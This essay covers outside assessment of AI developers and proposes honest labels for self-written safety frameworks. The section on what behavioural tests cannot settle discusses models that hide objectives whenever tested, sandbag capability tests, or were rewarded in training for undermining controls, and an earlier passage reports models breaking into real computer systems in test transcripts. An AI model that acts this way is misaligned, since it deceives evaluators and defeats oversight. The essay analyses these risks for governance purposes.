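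Transluce also states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which corrects the impression Altman gave two months earlier when he promised "employee-like access." Critics made the same point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. When approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

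OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Because the pilots are voluntary and only just beginning, this is a fair defence of starting small, but it does not justify the earlier promise. "Embedded assessor" also covers different jobs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

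Preparing records for an outside reviewer can expose mistakes before the reviewer reads them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and reported three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The first count was an honest mistake, but it might have stood for much longer if staff had not been preparing files for an outside reviewer.

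### The White House accord

Outside assessment may soon become normal for the largest developers. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

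The auditors will arrive a month before the standards. In January a company could truthfully announce that it had appointed an independent auditor under a White House accord, and many readers would assume the auditor was checking it against government rules. The early start may still be sensible, since auditors need time to learn how a company works.

The phrase "auditors or evaluators" also covers different kinds of checks. An evaluator may test one model for one danger, while an audit normally compares an organisation with stated requirements. OpenAI says its four pilots are part of keeping its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but none of the pilots would support a claim that OpenAI as a whole had passed an audit.

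### Dependence and the shortage of auditors

Every arrangement described here depends on the company's continued consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank cannot ask them to leave because it dislikes their findings. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

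METR's published work is the best answer to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, which an organisation trying to please the company would be unlikely to do. But the criticism of METR's authority is still valid, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't force it to do anything.

Few people can do this work. For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, who held about fifteen interviews, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so two of the largest developers now rely partly on the same small nonprofit. Large firms can add staff faster, and Anthropic has engaged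 the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, but such firms will still need people who understand how a test of an AI model can go wrong.

More auditors would not solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Developers seldom make standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Financial auditors share a definition of profit even when they disagree about a company's profits, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

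### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

In most safety tests, the tester gives a model a task and studies its behaviour. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such tests, however good, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is being tested will produce the same results as a model that has none.

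Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the tests would expose such a model half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. But if a model with a hidden objective would always recognise a test and behave well, the result would be clean whether or not the model had one, so the chance stays at 10% however many tests of that kind the auditor runs.

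Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties, such as bias or whether a model *has* a certain ability. They also admit that the main alternative, examining a model's internal workings, is not mature enough to cover what those tests miss. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, the detectors would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, and somebody would have to sort through the alarms. Outside assessors also rarely get the access needed to run such detectors.

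A developer can make a safety claim without knowing the model's goals, by arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe or that monitoring would stop it in time. In its October review, METR judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Testers can also look beyond the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will therefore examine whether training rewarded a model for undermining its controls, which a model cannot hide simply by behaving well in a test.

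The reply is convincing for today's models, but the argument from limited ability weakens with each more capable release. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, so the proposed AAL-2 audits include a search for this. If the argument fails, a developer has to rely more on its monitoring, and that part of Anthropic's case looked weaker to METR after it saw the unpublished examples.

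## How to label a self-written framework honestly

Labeling a self-written framework honestly costs very little, because the developer already knows who wrote it, which version is in force and who checked the developer's compliance with it. An outside audit of the developer's safety claims can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An honest label can keep readers from mistaking the framework for an international standard or an outside certificate, though it can't show whether the rules are any good.

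### What the label should contain

To judge a compliance claim, a reader needs to know who assessed what, against which document, what standing that document has, and what scope and dates the assessment covered. The nine fields below cover these points, with example entries for Larkfield, an imaginary start-up that sells a customer-service agent and has written its own safety rules.

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
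|---|---|
| Author and owner | Larkfield wrote these rules and can change them at any time |
| Standing | Company document; no standards body has approved it |
| Who was consulted | Twelve customers commented; none had a vote |
| Version and date | 2.1, 3 March 2026, with a list of changes since 2.0 |
| What someone assessed | The Larkfield Support agent, release 5 |
| Who assessed it, and who paid | Larkfield's own staff; an outside laboratory ran two of the 14 tests, and Larkfield paid it |
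| Scope | The English text version; not the voice version |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or the next release if that comes first |
| Where to verify | A public page with the rules, the test results and a contact |

A company should fill in every field, even if the entry is "nobody". If Larkfield left out the line on consultation, many readers would assume it had consulted someone. Without the list of changes, a company can loosen its rules and still say it follows them.

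Nine fields won't fit on a badge, so Larkfield also needs a short form, such as "Larkfield's own safety rules, v2.1. Checked by Larkfield." The badge itself has to name the author and the checker, since many visitors will never click through to the full label. People who repeat a claim also easily leave out these facts. Several descriptions of AIUC-1, for example, did not name the company that wrote it.

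### How MLCommons marks results it has not reviewed

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that mostly measure how fast AI systems run. Anyone can run the tests, but only members and approved test partners can submit their results for review. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes an unreviewed result to put the word "unverified" next to each score and add the sentence "Result not verified by MLCommons Association."

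The main text, table or figure must also name the organisation, the benchmark, its version and the system it tested. Anyone comparing an unverified score with a verified one must warn readers that the methods may differ.

MLCommons can enforce these rules because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Anyone can report a violation, and an offender has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also name the offender publicly, refuse its future results or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. A company that lets others use the name of its safety framework could set similar terms.

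Journalists may keep the word "unverified" when they repeat a claim. AIwire (2025) kept it when reporting that an Nvidia system had produced nearly 900,000 tokens (fragments of text) per second, though it added in the same sentence that no other system had come close, which may have left a stronger impression. This is only one case, but it suggests that journalists are more likely to repeat a single word beside the number than a footnote.

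MLCommons is stricter about AILuminate, its AI safety benchmark. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing unofficial results. A company that cites an official grade must include the language, the version, the system and the date it retrieved the grade. Companies may discuss practice results internally if they clearly mark them as unofficial, although MLCommons' own example of such a message gives a grade of "Very Good" without using the word "unofficial".

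A ban is easier to police than a label, but it stops critics from publishing bad results. Labelling is better for company frameworks because outsiders need to be able to test a company's claims and report what they find.

### Declaring compliance without a certifier

A company that has checked its own work can follow ISO/IEC 17050-1, the international standard for a supplier's declaration of conformity. It dates from 2004, and its publishers confirmed it again in October 2025. The declaration must identify its issuer and what it covers, and list the requirements it claims are met. It also needs a date, place, signature and any limits on its validity.

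Three of the rules would be especially useful for AI:

- The issuer remains responsible for the declaration and has to maintain, suspend or withdraw it as necessary. Citing an outside test does not reduce that responsibility.
- If a supplier delivers similar products over a period of time, the declaration must cover each one as delivered. A developer that retrains a model under the same name would have to make sure that the declaration is still true, or limit it to one release.
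- The person who reviews the results should preferably not be the one who signs. Even a company with two employees can manage this.

ISO/IEC also reject the term "self-certification", to avoid confusion with the work of certification bodies. But BSI, which sells the British edition, still tells manufacturers on its product page that the standard will let them "self-certify".

A second part of the standard covers the evidence behind a declaration. According to ISO/IEC, keeping this evidence on file can make others more willing to accept the declaration. Readers may not be able to tell from the evidence or the list of requirements who wrote those requirements, so a company that declares conformity with its own framework should say that it wrote the framework.

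A plain statement such as "We checked this ourselves" is harder to misread than a formal term such as "declaration of conformity". The Danish Safety Technology Authority (2020) often sees businesses confuse this declaration, which a manufacturer makes, with a certificate of conformity, which comes from a testing laboratory. If companies that sell regulated products mix up the two, their customers probably do too.

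### How ISO separates green claims from ecolabels

The ISO 14020 family of standards on environmental statements has separate rules for sellers' own claims and for third-party labels. ISO updated two of its members in 2026:

| Standard | Type of statement | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14021 | Self-declared claim, such as "recyclable" | The seller, or someone else who benefits from the sale |
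| ISO 14024 | Ecolabel for the best products in a category | A third party that runs a labelling programme |
| ISO 14025 | Environmental product declaration, with data on a product's whole life cycle | The company, after independent verification |

ISO 14021 is the closest model for a self-written safety framework. Since June, ISO's *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026) has required self-declared claims to be part of a documented programme and companies to keep more evidence for them. A 2025 draft stated that third-party audits were not required. In the final draft, ISO marked the older name for these claims, "Type II environmental label", as deprecated. "Self-declared" is a better name because "Type II" doesn't show who made the claim. AI developers that number their own safety levels could likewise use names that show the levels are self-declared.

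An ecolabel has to meet much stricter conditions. The 2025 draft of ISO 14024 required the organisation behind the label to show that its funding creates no conflict of interest, consult interested parties openly and make reasonable efforts to reach consensus. The organisation also needed appeals procedures and had to set its criteria for a defined period. The edition ISO published in May includes guidance on telling these ecolabels apart from other labels.

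The ISO family of standards separates the types of claim well, but shoppers see only the label. The EU's new restrictions on sustainability labels suggest legislators did not think voluntary rules were enough.

### How China numbers its standards

In China, the letters at the start of a standard's number show what kind of organisation issued it. Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System*, a guide from the American standards institute ANSI, lists the main prefixes:

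| Prefix | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GB | Mandatory national standard |
| GB/T | Voluntary national standard |
| GB/Z | National guidance document |
| DB | Local standard |
| T | Association standard |
| Q | Enterprise standard, which a company writes for itself |

Standards for particular industries have their own two-letter codes, but association standards have more detailed numbers. Under the China Information Association's rules for managing its standards, *中国信息协会团体标准管理办法*, each number consists of "T", the association's code "CIIA", a serial number and the year, so quoting the full number identifies the issuer and the edition. SAC/TC 286's *Association Standardization Code for Good Practice* (2026) is the draft revision of the national code of practice behind this system.

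This solves a problem that the IETF still has because it numbers both experimental documents and full standards as RFCs. If the Chinese system applied worldwide, Larkfield's rules would have a "Q" prefix and an industry group's would have a "T". But the codes only help people who know them, and some are easy to confuse. "GB/T" is a national standard, but "T" alone means that an association wrote it. For an international audience, "Larkfield company standard" would be clearer than any code.

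The prefix doesn't indicate quality either. Chinese companies that use their own standards must also disclose their products' functions and performance, so customers can judge a product by more than the number of its standard.

### Certificates, certification marks and safety seals

ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for certifiers of management systems, forbids them to let clients put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. A client may state on the packaging that it has a certified management system, but the statement must name the client, the type of system, the standard and the certifier, and must not imply that the product is certified. Software often has no packaging, so AI certifiers should explain how the rule applies to system cards, app stores and trust pages.

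Trademark law has a separate category for seals, called certification marks. An ordinary trademark identifies the company behind a product, while a certification mark shows that the product meets requirements set by the mark's owner. In the United States, the owner can lose the registration if it makes or sells the goods or services that carry the mark, or discriminates against products that qualify. The European Union does not let a business own an EU certification mark for the kind of goods or services it supplies, and it requires the owner to file rules stating what the mark certifies and how the owner tests for it.

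A developer that sells AI models therefore could not properly own a certification mark for safe AI models and award it to its own models. A nonprofit that sells no models could own one. AIUC probably could too, because it certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them but does not sell them. The law addresses this obvious conflict of interest but leaves many others alone. For example, a consortium might own a mark even if all its members sell models.

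Developers can avoid the rule by registering a safety badge as an ordinary trademark. They may then print ® beside it, which looks official but shows only that they have registered the name or logo, not that a trademark office has tested the model. Buyers can check the trademark register to see whether a badge is a certification mark and, in the EU, read the rules for its use.

### Four claims rewritten

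The rewritten claims below use invented details, but the originals resemble claims that companies make.

| Overclaim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "Larkfield-1 is the safety standard for AI agents." | "Larkfield-1 is our own set of safety requirements for AI agents. Twelve customers commented on version 2.1, and no standards body has approved it." |
| "Our agent identity protocol is under review at the IETF." | "In October 2026 we posted our protocol as an individual Internet-Draft. No IETF working group has adopted it, and it expires in April 2027 unless we update it." |
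| "Our model is certified to ISO/IEC 42001." | "Certifier A has certified the management system for our model to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, until June 2028. It did not certify the model." |
| "Our new model is compliant with our safety framework." | "Our safety team concluded on 20 November 2026 that release 5 met version 2.1 of our own framework. Nobody outside the company checked this. Version 2.1 lowered the required refusal rate from 99% to 95%." |

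A reader of the first rewrite learns that Larkfield can ignore its customers' comments and change the requirements whenever it likes. A buyer who wants a requirement to be binding should copy it into the contract, with the version number.

In the second, the company admits that the IETF has not endorsed its protocol. An engineer may still want to try it, but will know that the design could change or disappear. A journalist can also use the dates to easily check whether the company is still working on the proposal.

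The third gives the buyer a certifier to contact and a reason to ask separately for the model's test results.

The fourth rewrite is probably the most valuable, because without it outsiders could learn very little from the claim. With it, a customer can see that the model might have failed under last year's rules and ask why the threshold fell. A marketing department will like this rewrite least. But the change may have a good reason, such as a test that counted too many harmless questions as dangerous, and the company can explain that in the next sentence.

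### Will readers use the label?

People may miss a disclosure or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the value of coins in a jar. Participants saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from people who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

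Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when participants did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Participants who knew about it discounted the advice more, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so the disclosure left them worse off.

The experiment suggests that labels may not be enough by themselves. "Larkfield paid for these tests" may make readers a little more sceptical while Larkfield feels free to exaggerate more. But the participants had no way to check the advice, whereas a business customer can read Larkfield's test results or ask for another test, so "where to verify" is one of the most important fields. The experiment also tested a disclosed conflict of interest rather than a statement about who wrote a set of rules, and readers may find the latter simpler to act on.

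Regulators or buyers' groups should test a label before adopting it widely. They could show two groups of procurement staff the same trust page, with the label for only one group, then ask who wrote the rules and who checked the product. If both groups gave the same answers, the label would need a new design.

### Costs, unfair discounts and weak rules

A small project can fill in the label honestly in a few minutes, even without a lawyer or a compliance team. "One volunteer wrote these rules, and nobody has checked whether the software meets them" is a good entry. Experience in China suggests that simple declarations can work on a large scale. According to SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, a report from a European standards project in China, 55,962 companies published 370,000 enterprise standards through self-declaration in 2019. The figures do not show how much work this took or how many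 of the companies were small.

A label costs more if it requires outside verification, and small companies should not have to buy an audit just to describe their own documents. MLCommons reviews results only from members and test partners, so a small laboratory's score may be "unverified" because the laboratory has not joined. Readers may wrongly take the word as a criticism. A label such as "We have not asked anyone to verify this result" would be fairer.

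The label could also lead people to undervalue good private standards. ISO warned in 2010 that people may hear "private" as "lesser", and a customer might reject a demanding company framework in favour of a weak consensus standard. The label reduces this risk by using neutral wording and letting the company list strengths, such as outside tests or the many critics it consulted. Some frameworks will still be unfairly undervalued, but this seems less harmful than the present confusion, since a company can answer doubts about its rules by publishing better evidence.

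Weak content is a harder problem. Suppose Larkfield's framework has a single requirement, that the chief executive "considers safety" before each release. Larkfield could fill in all nine fields truthfully, and doing so might make the framework look more serious than it is. A tenth field could list the framework's most demanding measurable requirement and the result. Larkfield would have to write "none", while a stricter competitor could write "refuses at least 99.9% of requests in our weapons test; result 99.94%".

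Even that number would depend on how hard the test was, so a buyer who needs assurance has to pay someone to examine it, ideally at a stated assurance level. Companies should also avoid using the label as a credential. If Larkfield advertised that it was "transparency labelled", it would be making a new overclaim.
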